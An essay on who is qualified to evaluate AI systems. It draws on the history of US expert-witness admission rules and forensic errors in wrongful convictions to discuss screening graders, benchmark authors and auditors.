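# Who is qualified to evaluate AI: standards for expert evaluators and auditors, and what courts have learned from screening expert witnesses

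## Who evaluates AI systems, and how courts admit expert witnesses

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, hospitals and law firms consult the results before they buy one, and governments use evaluations to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Evaluators are the people, organisations and programs whose judgement contributes to the result, and they seldom have to show that they are good at the job. They include doctors who decide whether a model's advice was safe and AI models that mark other models' answers.

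Courts have dealt with a similar problem for far longer. Judges and jurors decide cases that depend on toxicology, engineering or DNA, though most of them have no training in these subjects. They rely on expert witnesses, whom the law allows to give opinions because of their special knowledge. American courts have had a stated test for such witnesses since 1923 and have changed it several times. They have also admitted experts whose evidence was worthless, which sometimes led to wrongful convictions, so anyone who borrows the courts' rules should also study their mistakes.

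### The jobs inside one evaluation

Many people contributed to HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model under test has to answer. Some of the conversations came from doctors who were trying to trip up a model, and AI models generated many of the others. A group of 262 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria for good and bad answers, such as whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion carries points, and harmful content loses points. An AI model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each answer meets. OpenAI also had doctors write their own answers for comparison, and it checked some of GPT-4.1's verdicts against those of doctors.

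Evaluating an AI system involves several jobs. Someone writes the questions, and someone supplies the reference answers or, in HealthBench, the criteria used in their place. Someone serves as the human baseline by doing the same task as the model, so that readers can compare the two. A grader, which can be a model such as GPT-4.1, marks the answers. A person may be good at one of these jobs and poor at another, and mistakes in each job affect the results differently. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses marks. If the doctors in the baseline were rushed or worked outside their specialty, the model looks better than it should. A lenient grader raises every score but may not change how the models rank.

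Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a separate job, which HealthBench does not involve. A virologist might spend days trying to get usable laboratory instructions out of a model, or a security specialist might run it on a test network to see how far it can break in. Testers often find that the model could not do the dangerous thing, but the reliability of that finding depends on their skill, since an unskilled tester would also find nothing. Auditing is another separate job, in which an outside party checks a developer's safety practices or its compliance with rules. Auditors need some knowledge of AI, but they also need to be able to read records, question staff and notice which documents are missing.

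### From general acceptance to reliability

The oldest American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Other courts adopted the phrase. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges, a judge applying *Frye* could essentially count how many scientists in the relevant field accepted a technique. This made the judge's work easy, since it required no view about whether the technique was any good, but it also kept sound new work out of court until the field accepted it.

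The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975. Rule 702, the one on expert testimony, allowed a qualified witness to testify if specialised knowledge would assist the judge or jury, and it made no mention of *Frye*. Courts disagreed for eighteen years about whether general acceptance was still the test. The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs in that case blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that their mothers had taken in pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, on the drug's chemical structure and on a reanalysis of older epidemiological data, and the trial court excluded them because scientists did not generally accept these as ways of proving cause. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the only test. Instead it made the trial judge a gatekeeper, who must find that scientific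 testimony is both relevant and reliable before a jury hears it, and it suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards that control how people apply it;
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

The Court called the inquiry flexible and did not intend the factors as a checklist. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented from this part of the decision, objected that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists". The plaintiffs still lost when the case returned to the appeals court, which observed that their experts had done their Bendectin research solely for the litigation, that no one had peer reviewed it, and that the experts had not explained their method. The court held that what remained, "the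 experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", was not enough.

The National Academies discuss *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) as an example of evidence that passes. The witness's opinion came from STRmix, a computer program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Scientists had tested it on mixtures they had made in the laboratory, so they knew whose DNA was in each one, and 99.1% of the time it correctly excluded people who had not contributed. More than fifty peer-reviewed articles discussed it, an association of forensic laboratories had written standards for software of its kind, and the FBI used it. The trial judge nonetheless kept the evidence out, and the appeals court reversed that decision.

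An expert can use a respectable method and still reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, as happened in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner was a Georgia electrician who had worked for years with his hands in transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer, and his experts testified that the PCBs had probably contributed to it. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court examined the studies the experts relied on. The animal studies involved infant mice that had been injected with massive doses and had developed a different type of cancer. Researchers at an Italian factory had found more lung cancer deaths than expected but had declined to link them to PCBs. The increase in lung cancer deaths at a Monsanto plant was not statistically significant. A Norwegian study did not mention PCBs, and the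 people in a Japanese study had also consumed toxic rice oil. The Court concluded that there was an "analytical gap" between the data and the experts' opinion, and that a judge need not admit a conclusion connected to the evidence only by the expert's word.

Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the ruling, arguing that the experts had weighed the studies together and that rejecting each study separately did not answer their reasoning. His argument had merit, and in 2011 a federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in a case about benzene and leukaemia. *Joiner* requires experts to explain how they got from the evidence to their conclusion, but it should not be read as requiring every piece of evidence to prove that conclusion by itself. People who interpret AI evaluations often need to give a similar explanation, for instance when they take a high score on written medical questions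 as proof that a model is safe with patients.

*Daubert* addressed only scientific testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a tyre blowout on a minivan in which a passenger died. The witness, Dennis Carlson, was a tyre analyst with a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years' experience at Michelin, and the trial judge did not doubt his qualifications. Carlson looked for four signs that the owner had underinflated or overloaded the tyre. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that a defect had caused the blowout. This tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed all four signs to a slight degree, but Carlson judged none of them significant. He could not tell from the wear whether the tyre had covered 10,000 miles or 50,000. He formed his first conclusions from photographs and inspected the tyre only on the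 morning of his first deposition.

The Court upheld his exclusion and held that the gatekeeping duty covers all expert testimony, including testimony based on skill and experience. A judge may ask how often an experience-based method has given wrong results. General acceptance does little to support a witness whose whole discipline is unreliable, and the Court gave astrology as an example. The duty is meant to ensure that experts show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in their ordinary practice. This is probably the most useful of the decisions for AI evaluation, because so many evaluators rely on experience, as Carlson did. A doctor who marks an answer as unsafe, for example, is usually drawing on experience and seldom on a tested procedure.

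### Rule 702 as it stands

The federal rulemakers wrote the substance of these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000 and amended it again with effect from 1 December 2023. A witness can now qualify as an expert by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The side that calls the witness must then demonstrate to the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
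- the testimony has enough facts or data behind it;
- reliable principles and methods produced it;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The rule's wording on what the side calling an expert must demonstrate is new, but the standard of proof is not. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024), a law professor and the responsible committee's reporter since 1996, explains how the wording was added. The standard had always applied, but a reader had to find it in a footnote to *Daubert* and in an older case. Many judges missed or ignored it. When an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method, they treated the defect as a question of "weight" for jurors to consider, and let the expert testify. The committee put the standard into the rule so that judges would decide these points before the jury heard the expert.

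The 2023 amendment also changed the last condition in the list from whether the expert had applied the methods reliably to whether the opinion reflects a reliable application of them. A judge can therefore compare what the expert plans to say with what the method can support. To show how the two can differ, the National Academies cite a 2018 case in which an expert on mobile phone records testified to the precise location of a defendant's phone, although the technology could only place a phone within a general area.

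Capra also drafted a separate rule for forensic witnesses, which would have required the side calling them to produce empirical studies of the method's accuracy and an empirical demonstration that the particular witness could apply it. The committee rejected the draft because it overlapped with Rule 702, no one had a good definition of "forensic", and members were uneasy about singling out one group of experts when others were questionable too. A federal judge can still ask how a witness has performed on tests, but Rule 702 does not expressly require anyone to supply the results, so even the courts treat proficiency, meaning measured accuracy at the task in hand, as optional.

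Britain and Canada have shorter tests. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case about a home carer who slipped on an icy path, the UK Supreme Court set out four considerations: whether the evidence will assist the court, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supports the evidence. English judges have also drawn on these. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R v Mohan* (1994) that expert evidence must be relevant and necessary, must come from a properly qualified expert and must not be barred by any other exclusionary rule. In 2015 it added that a judge may refuse to hear an expert who is unable or unwilling to be fair and non-partisan. American judges normally leave an expert's bias for the jury to weigh. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that a trial court was wrong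 to exclude an expert for favouring plaintiffs and for his ties to their lawyers.

### Four questions to ask of an evaluator

Local differences aside, these tests assess whether a witness is competent, has that competence in the relevant field, reaches answers by a reliable method, and is independent of the party that pays. The same four criteria apply to an AI evaluator.

Whether an expert is qualified and whether his method is reliable are separate questions, as *Braun v. Lorillard* (1996) shows. The plaintiff wanted to prove that asbestos in cigarette filters had caused a fatal cancer, but laboratory tests of the dead man's lung tissue, by the usual methods, had found no fibres of the relevant kind. The plaintiff's side then hired an expert on asbestos in building materials, who heated the tissue to a high temperature, as he would a building material, and found the fibres. He was competent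 in his own field, but he did not know how specialists test human tissue, had never tried his method on tissue before this lawsuit, and admitted that the heat could change the sample's chemistry. The appeals court agreed that the jury should not hear his testimony. Judge Posner wrote in the opinion that the point of *Daubert* was to stop lawyers from paying well-credentialed scientists for conclusions that their normal methods would not have produced.

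A degree or licence is mainly evidence of competence, and only indirect evidence. It does little to answer the other three questions. Yet most published descriptions of AI evaluators give only a credential, such as "board-certified physicians" or "PhD-level experts".

### Does the argument for borrowing from courts hold?

The case for applying courtroom tests to AI evaluation starts with decision-makers who rely on experts because they cannot directly judge the specialised knowledge their decisions depend on. Experts vary in quality, and a layperson cannot reliably pick out the good ones just by listening to them. Decision-makers therefore need a way to screen experts that does not require the expertise they lack.

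The starting premise is close to official doctrine in court. The note accompanying the 2023 amendment, which Capra reprints, justifies gatekeeping on the ground that jurors may be unable to assess an expert's methods or to notice when a conclusion goes beyond them. The premise is true of only some AI tasks. A buyer can run a computer program that a model writes, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. No one needs to check the grader's credentials in those cases, though it still matters who chose the tests. But a hospital manager or an official has to rely on someone else's judgment of medical advice, a legal memorandum, or a report that a model cannot help anyone grow a dangerous virus.

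Waiting for results, such as whether patients got better, is sometimes the right way to avoid this reliance on experts, but it is slow, and people can be harmed in the meantime. In one respect, users of AI evaluations rely on experts even more than jurors do, because jurors hear an expert's reasons and watch a lawyer attack them, while readers of a benchmark usually see only a number.

Capra quotes a survey in which 84% of lawyers said that an expert's adamant support for their position was an important consideration in choosing one, and 64% of the experts thought that willingness to draw firm conclusions was important to being retained. Such a market rewards confidence, and there is no obvious reason to think that confident experts are more accurate. We can only guess whether AI developers choose evaluators the same way, but a company that hopes for a reassuring result has a similar motive.

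The last step is the difficult one, because the gatekeeper is usually a layperson too. In *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), a trial judge held a full hearing on two witnesses in pharmacology and chemistry, admitted to not knowing enough to exclude them, and let both testify to the jury. The appeals court called this an abdication. That is fair as a matter of law, but requiring judges to decide does not give them the knowledge to decide well. The *Daubert* factors are an attempt to get around this problem. A judge who cannot follow the toxicology can still ask whether anybody has tested the method and how often it fails, though this helps only if somebody has done the tests. The argument therefore supports having some kind of screen and suggests some of what it should contain, but it does not show that the courts' version works.

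### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts rely on the opposing side to challenge expert witnesses. Under Rule 702, a judge doesn't have to make findings about an expert unless the other side objects, and once the expert is admitted, the law relies on cross-examination and rival experts to expose weak evidence. AI evaluation has almost none of these checks. A developer often selects the evaluators, pays them and decides what to publish. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) analysed the related case of impact assessments, in which developers report on the effects of their own systems. They argue that developers hold most of the information and can choose which consequences to record, because they write most or all of the documentation. Developers also have a reason to avoid learning about dangers, since the law can hold a company liable for those it knew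 about. People affected by a system have few ways to see such an assessment, let alone contest it.

The paper is a conceptual study of mostly American regulation, and it predates the current wave of audit laws. Its description of who holds the information still fits many evaluations. Outside researchers criticize public benchmarks, and rival companies have strong reason to do the same, but nobody has to respond to them, and they cannot regrade answers they have never seen. A rule that applies only when someone objects would therefore do very little for AI, so checks on evaluators have to be routine.

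Repetition, however, gives AI evaluation an advantage. Carlson gave one opinion about one tyre, and no one will ever know for certain whether he was right. A grader may mark thousands of answers to the same kind of question. An organiser can mix in seeded items, which are cases with known answers that the grader cannot tell from the rest, and count the mistakes, much as the makers of the laboratory DNA mixtures did with STRmix. If a grader gets 5 out of 50 seeded items wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%, which is too wide to be of much use. With 50 mistakes in 500 items, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to about 8% to 13%. Few trial judges have a figure like that for an expert witness, but an evaluation with thousands of items could produce one for its graders at modest extra cost.

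This works only if someone knows the right answers to the seeded items, which becomes harder as the questions approach the edge of what experts know. Items with undisputed answers may well also be easier than the others. The advantage applies mostly to grading and, to a lesser extent, to writing questions and reference answers. A team that probes a new model for dangerous abilities may have a few weeks and a single model, and an auditor may visit a developer once a year. Their position is much closer to Carlson's, because they make one hard judgement at a time, with no tally of past errors to consult. To screen them, a gatekeeper has to fall back on the same indirect signs that judges use: training, experience, the fit between the expert's field and the question, and who is paying.

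## How courts came to admit unreliable experts

A trial seldom shows whether an expert witness was right. DNA testing, which reached American criminal courts in the late 1980s, gave researchers a chance to check. Laboratories tested hair and semen that police had kept from old cases, and the results cleared hundreds of convicted people. Forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution in many of those trials, and most of the transcripts still existed.

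### What analysts told juries

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, identified 156 exonerated people whose trials had included forensic testimony and obtained transcripts for 137 of them. They counted testimony as invalid if its conclusion misstated the empirical data or had no data to support it. They found invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials (60%). It came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, hospitals and other practices in 25 states, so a few rogue witnesses cannot account for it.

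Gary Dotson, the first American cleared by DNA testing after a conviction, went to prison for rape in 1979. The state's analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which 11% of white people have. The analyst did not mention that the victim had type B blood too. Her fluids were mixed with the semen, so everything the test detected could have come from her, and 100% of men could have left the semen. The laboratory's method was sound, but the jury heard the 11% figure instead.

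Other analysts made up their numbers or miscalculated them. At Timothy Durham's trial, one testified that about 5% of people have hair of his reddish-yellow colour, although nobody has data on how common such features are. In Perry Mitchell's case, the semen came from a man with a blood type that 35% of people share. The analyst halved the figure to 17.5%, apparently to leave out women, but 35% of men have that type too.

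The 60% can't be generalized to all criminal trials, because every defendant in the sample was innocent, nearly all the cases involved a sexual assault, and most of the convictions date from the 1980s. Garrett and Neufeld do not claim that the testimony caused the convictions, since the juries almost always had other evidence too. Both had represented some of the exonerated people, and the students who checked their coding could see how the two had classified each case. But they put the transcripts online, so anyone can check the classifications against the testimony.

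### The FBI's hair examiners

In microscopic hair comparison, an examiner places a hair from the crime scene beside one from the suspect and compares features such as colour and thickness. A clear difference can help rule out the suspect. A resemblance is much harder to interpret because researchers have not established how often hairs from different people look the same, as the ABA Journal noted in *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000*.

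The FBI agreed to review its old hair cases after three men were exonerated. A different FBI examiner had testified against each man. The FBI worked with the Justice Department, an association of defence lawyers and the Innocence Project, which represents prisoners who may be innocent. The partners announced their first results in April 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at Least 90% of Cases*. They had identified nearly 3,000 cases and reviewed about 500. In 268 trials an examiner gave testimony that helped to incriminate the defendant, and in 257 of these, or 96%, the examiner made erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners, 26 made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine of these 33 defendants had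 already been executed.

Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis: here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) describes the errors. Some examiners stated or implied that a hair came from the defendant and nobody else. Some gave a probability for the match without data to support it. Others cited the number of hairs they had compared in their careers, as if long experience showed how rare a resemblance was.

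The 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated what the hair comparison could show, not the share in which the hair belonged to someone else. Houck and Budowle (2002) is a better guide to wrong matches because it used DNA to retest hairs from FBI casework. Of the 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable, 9, or about 11%, came from different people. An examiner could therefore have accurately testified that the hair might be the defendant's, but that nobody knew how many other people it might belong to. Few did. The FBI had also taught some of the same flawed language to several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses, and the review did not cover their cases.

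### Bite marks

Bite-mark analysts, who are usually dentists, compare marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. The method depends on three premises: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that analysts can capture and interpret the identifying features. *Bitemark Analysis*, a review by Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, found a lack of support for all three, according to Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published the review as a draft in 2022 and finalised it the next year with minor changes.

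*Argument Without Teeth*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that the reviewers went through about 400 publications and that none established that skin reliably records a dental pattern. A 2011 experiment by Mary Bush and colleagues found that skin does so very unreliably. Analysts also have no agreed standard for how many points of similarity, or of what quality, make a mark worth using as evidence. Researchers in a field can evidently publish for decades without testing its premises, which is a reason to be careful with *Daubert*'s question about peer review and publication.

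Kennedy Brewer's case shows how hard it was to exclude such testimony. A Mississippi jury convicted him of murder after a dentist, Michael West, gave bite-mark evidence against him. The state's supreme court rejected his challenges to that evidence in 1998 and 2002, and DNA testing later cleared him.

### Wrong identifications and overstated ones

John Morgan, a consultant, carried out a larger study for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, which summarised it in *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023). He coded the 1,391 forensic examinations in 732 exonerations that a national registry had linked to false or misleading forensic evidence. He found some kind of error in 891 of them, but separated wrong identifications from other problems, such as exaggerated testimony or evidence that police failed to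 report.

| Method | Examinations | Any error | Wrong identification or classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bite marks | 44 | 77% | 73% |
| Shoe and foot impressions | 32 | 66% | 41% |
| Blood typing and similar tests | 204 | 68% | 26% |
| Firearms | 66 | 39% | 26% |
| Hair comparison | 143 | 59% | 20% |
| Fingerprints | 87 | 46% | 18% |
| DNA | 64 | 64% | 14% |

These percentages come from cases that had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often a fingerprint examiner errs in ordinary work. Comparing the last two columns shows that when bite-mark evidence failed, the analyst had usually made a wrong identification, but with hair, blood typing and even DNA, most of the failures were of other kinds. Testing only whether analysts could do the laboratory work would have missed many of these other failures.

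Morgan also found that most of the errors in hair testimony conformed to the standards of their time. A judge who asked whether the field had standards would have heard that it did. Nearly all the fingerprint errors, by contrast, involved fraud or uncertified examiners who clearly broke basic rules, so enforcing the existing rules could have prevented many of them.

### The reports of 2009 and 2016

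Courts had been warned of these problems. In 2009 a National Academy of Sciences committee published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a study Congress had requested. Its central finding, quoted by Garrett and Neufeld, was that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method except DNA analysis could connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The committee wanted an independent federal institute to set standards, including standard wording for reports and testimony. It called the legal system "ill-equipped" to correct forensic science.

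Seven years later the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, on methods that compare features such as fingerprints, bullets or teeth. The council asked for studies in which examiners judge samples whose source the researchers know. On that basis it accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person and of simple mixtures. It also accepted fingerprint comparison, but warned that false matches were more common than jurors would expect. It found bite-mark analysis far from valid and saw little prospect of improving it.

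Prosecutors and forensic practitioners disputed parts of both reports, and few judges changed their practice. Capra writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that most courts have "not budged from precedent" in response to the reports. Several habits and constraints help explain this.

### Judges who could not apply the tests

*Daubert* gave judges a job few had trained for. Under *Frye*, as the Harvard Law Review note *Admitting Doubt* (2010) puts it, that job had in effect been outsourced to scientists. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges, 71% of those approached for the first interview. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, but when asked what the *Daubert* factors meant, only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a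 test it could fail, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, which was the *Frye* test.

The researchers decided what counted as a clear understanding, so a judge with a rough but adequate understanding may not have met their standard. The survey is also 25 years old. In a later national survey, CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), judges still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though less than lawyers and laypeople do. They reported holding an admissibility hearing in 14.7% of past cases and ruling forensic evidence inadmissible in 13.5%. The full paper, *Judges and forensic science education*, reports that judges with more training excluded more evidence but did not rate the methods as less reliable than other judges did. Training may have made them more willing to act on doubts they already had,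 or judges already inclined to do so may have sought out the training.

Judges do not often use error rates in their rulings, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (Meixner and Diamond, 2014). Even a judge who asks about them may get a useless answer. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for his method's error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. His testimony had presumably helped to convict them, so a mistake that persuaded the jury would have counted as a success. This judge saw the problem, but one who did not understand error rates might have accepted the figure.

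An official or hospital manager is in the same position when an AI developer reports that its automated grader agrees with doctors 90% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the doctors were, which answers they graded, and how often the grader would agree with them by chance.

### Admission because earlier courts had admitted the method

Judges in the CSAFE survey ranked bite marks and shoeprints as the least reliable forensic evidence, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. A judge who doubts a method still has to deal with earlier decisions that allowed it. In *United States v. Casey* (2013), a firearms expert said he was 100% certain that two items matched. Four years after the National Academy's report, the court chose to stay "faithful to the long-standing tradition" of admitting qualified ballistics experts without limits. In 2006 a federal appeals court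 had found nothing wrong with letting a jury hear that shoeprint identification has an error rate of zero.

Following precedent makes sense on questions of law, where people in similar situations should get similar treatment. It also saves time when an earlier court examined the evidence thoroughly, as with DNA, which doesn't need a fresh hearing in every trial. But whether examiners can match a bullet to a gun is a question of fact, and further rulings admitting such testimony add no data about it. If the early courts did not look closely, later courts that follow them repeat the mistake, with more rulings to cite in support.

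Researchers do something similar when they choose a benchmark because earlier papers reported scores on it. This is reasonable because readers want to compare models, but long use does not show that the reference answers are right or that the questions test the ability the benchmark is named for.

### Leaving reliability to the jury

Fred Zain, the state's analyst in West Virginia, prepared a chart of blood-group figures for the case against Glen Woodall. He halved one figure to count only men, the same error as in Perry Mitchell's case. Woodall's lawyer noticed the mistake and asked the court to exclude the chart. According to Garrett and Neufeld, the judge refused, saying, "That's something the jury will have to determine." The jurors had no way to determine it, because they could not be expected to know how blood groups are distributed between the sexes. They convicted Woodall, and DNA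 testing later exonerated him.

He was treating the chart's reliability as a question of weight. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group on the defence side of civil litigation, reviewed more than 1,000 federal trial court opinions on expert testimony from 2020. JD Supra's *The New Daubert Standard* reports that 65% of them did not cite the standard of proof the judge was supposed to apply, and that 6% cited both that standard and a contradictory presumption in favour of admitting experts. A judge can apply a standard without citing it, so the first figure probably overstates the problem, but citing two contradictory standards is harder to excuse.

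The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 addresses this habit by stating the standard of proof in the rule itself, and in its note the committee called earlier rulings that left such flaws to jurors incorrect. Capra had wanted to go further. He collected reported federal criminal cases and found that a forensic expert had overstated a conclusion in about 25% of them, so he drafted a clause forbidding any expert to overstate a conclusion. The Justice Department objected that its own guidelines already covered overstatement. Some committee members feared endless disputes over single words, such as whether an accident investigator may say "definitely". The committee settled for a smaller change in wording and a note. In the note, it told forensic experts to avoid claiming 100% certainty when their method is subjective and asked judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible.

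Appeals courts have since become stricter, at least in their written opinions. Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, count ten federal appeals courts that arguably now apply the rule as the committee intended. They wrote for a meeting of defence lawyers and welcome the trend, but they also report decisions that go against it. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit reversed a judgment of more than $20 million because the damages expert's opinion lacked sufficient support. Another appeals court ruled in January 2025 that a trial judge cannot skip screening an expert just because the other side has one too, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which also favours strict screening. But in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* (2025), the Fourth Circuit decided two to one that a trial judge had gone too far by rejecting an expert's factual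 assumptions, which it considered a matter of weight rather than admissibility. In January 2026, a federal trial court in Missouri was still applying the old version of the rule.

It is less clear that outcomes have changed. CRA, a consultancy that tracks rulings on damages experts in patent cases, found that judges excluded such experts only slightly more often in 2024 than in 2015–2023. Patent damages are a narrow sample, though, and 2024 was the first full year after the amendment. *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* (Debrosse and Patterson, 2025), written for plaintiffs' lawyers, called the situation "murky" 18 months after the amendment.

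Almost all the decisions that Mickus and colleagues discuss are civil, although the project began with a phone call from PCAST's co-chair about forensic evidence. In one of the few criminal cases, *United States v. Jackasal* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit upheld an expert's identification of a drug as fentanyl, remarking that the defendant had given no reason to doubt that the method was the "gold standard". The identification may well have been correct, but under the amended rule the prosecution must show that the method is reliable. The federal rule also does not bind state courts, where the FBI's hair examiners gave most of their testimony.

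When an organisation publishes benchmark scores without checking its graders, and mentions in an appendix that some marks may be wrong, it likewise leaves readers to judge how reliable the scores are, which they cannot do.

### Defendants without experts of their own

In the trials that Garrett and Neufeld studied, the defence could rarely expose bad evidence. It called an expert in only 19 of the 137 trials. Most states did not routinely pay for forensic experts for defendants who could not afford them, and judges often refused requests for money. Lawyers without an expert seldom asked the prosecution's analyst about the flaws. The defence experts gave valid testimony in all 19 trials and often pointed out the prosecution analysts' mistakes.

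Even a defence expert was not always enough to counter unreliable testimony. At Gerald Davis's trial in West Virginia, an expert whom the defence paid $100 told the jury that the semen could not have come from Davis. Fred Zain, the analyst in Woodall's case, had explained away the same test result by suggesting that bacteria had contaminated the sample. The jury believed Zain, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction.

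Appeals seldom helped, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on evidence and can overlook an error if other evidence supports the verdict. An Illinois court overlooked one in the case of Larry Ollins. An analyst had falsely told the jury that Ollins's blood sample matched the semen, but the court thought an eyewitness account corroborated the result. DNA testing later showed that Ollins was innocent, so the eyewitness account was no more reliable than the analyst's testimony. A court that excuses weak evidence because other weak evidence supports it may be relying on two mistakes.

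Davis's lawyer struggled to gather the resources for a challenge, and outside researchers who doubt a developer's safety evaluation often lack them. These researchers need access to the model and test transcripts, money for computing, and specialists who can regrade the answers. The developer controls much of this.

### Screening that keeps out sound evidence

Many plaintiffs' lawyers and some legal scholars complain instead that judges exclude too much expert testimony in civil cases where people sue companies over injuries they blame on a drug, a chemical or a faulty product. The plaintiff has the burden of proof and usually needs an expert to show what caused the injury. If the judge excludes that expert, the case often ends without a trial, whereas a defendant who loses an expert can still win. Even an unsuccessful challenge to the expert costs the plaintiff money for longer reports and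 an extra hearing, and some people with good claims will settle cheaply or not sue at all.

*Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases Since the Daubert Decision*, a RAND study by Dixon and Gill (2001), examined 399 federal opinions in civil cases from 1980 to 1999. Judges excluded a larger share of challenged evidence in the years after *Daubert*. Successful requests to end a case before trial roughly doubled, and about 90% of these went against plaintiffs. In *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, Jurs describes earlier research that interpreted such increases as a sign that standards had tightened and that this had encouraged litigants to file more challenges. However, the opinions that judges choose to write up are not a random sample of cases. A rising exclusion rate also does not show how many of the excluded experts were right, though some surely deserved to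 be excluded.

An appeal occasionally identifies a trial judge who did not address part of an expert's evidence. Mickus and colleagues describe *Hillman v. Toro* (2026), a lawnmower injury case in which the plaintiffs' expert said the mower was defective because it had no independent mechanical brake. The trial judge rejected his evidence without addressing this point. The Seventh Circuit agreed with most of the exclusions but revived the brake theory because mowers with such brakes, including one made by Toro, were already on sale.

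*Navigating Expert Reliability* (Risinger, 2000) compared civil and criminal rulings on the reliability of expert testimony. Civil defendants who challenged a plaintiff's expert won most of the time, while criminal defendants who challenged the government's experts almost always lost. The sample consists of reported decisions, and lawyers may choose their civil challenges more carefully, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It is surprising because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so one would expect judges to be at least as demanding about the evidence for it as they are about the evidence for a damages claim.

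In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) questioned whether the formal test matters much. A defendant sued in a state court can often move the case to a federal one, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* is stricter than *Frye*, defendants in a *Frye* state have an extra reason to move, and they lose it when the state adopts *Daubert*. Cheng and Yoon compared how the rate of such moves changed in Connecticut, which adopted *Daubert* in 1997, and neighbouring New York, which did not, and then extended the analysis to other states. They found no significant difference.

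This design measures what lawyers did when their clients' money was at stake, which is better evidence than their opinions about which standard is stricter. It cannot show whether judges in the two kinds of state admitted the same experts, or whether either group admitted the right ones. The totals could also hide a real effect, because defendants move cases for other reasons, such as a more favourable jury, and most injury suits do not depend on disputed science. The result is compatible with Dixon and Gill's if *Daubert* made judges everywhere more suspicious of experts, whatever test their state formally used. It also fits Gatowski and colleagues' finding that judges gave general acceptance the most weight.

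Anyone who writes rules for AI evaluators should therefore consider who will have to meet them. If regulators treat a model as safe until someone proves otherwise, strict requirements for evaluators will mostly silence critics with small budgets, as strict requirements for expert witnesses have silenced some injured plaintiffs. If the developer has to prove its model is safe, the requirements will apply to the evaluators it hires, and it can afford to meet them.

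## Credentials and demonstrated proficiency

A credential is a degree, licence, certificate, publication or length of service that someone offers as a sign of competence. A radiologist's licence is a credential, while a record of finding 46 of the 50 tumours in a set of scans, with few false alarms, is evidence of proficiency. People with credentials tend to be more proficient, since years of training usually improve their skills. But they may have trained for a different task, and some people finish their training without becoming proficient.

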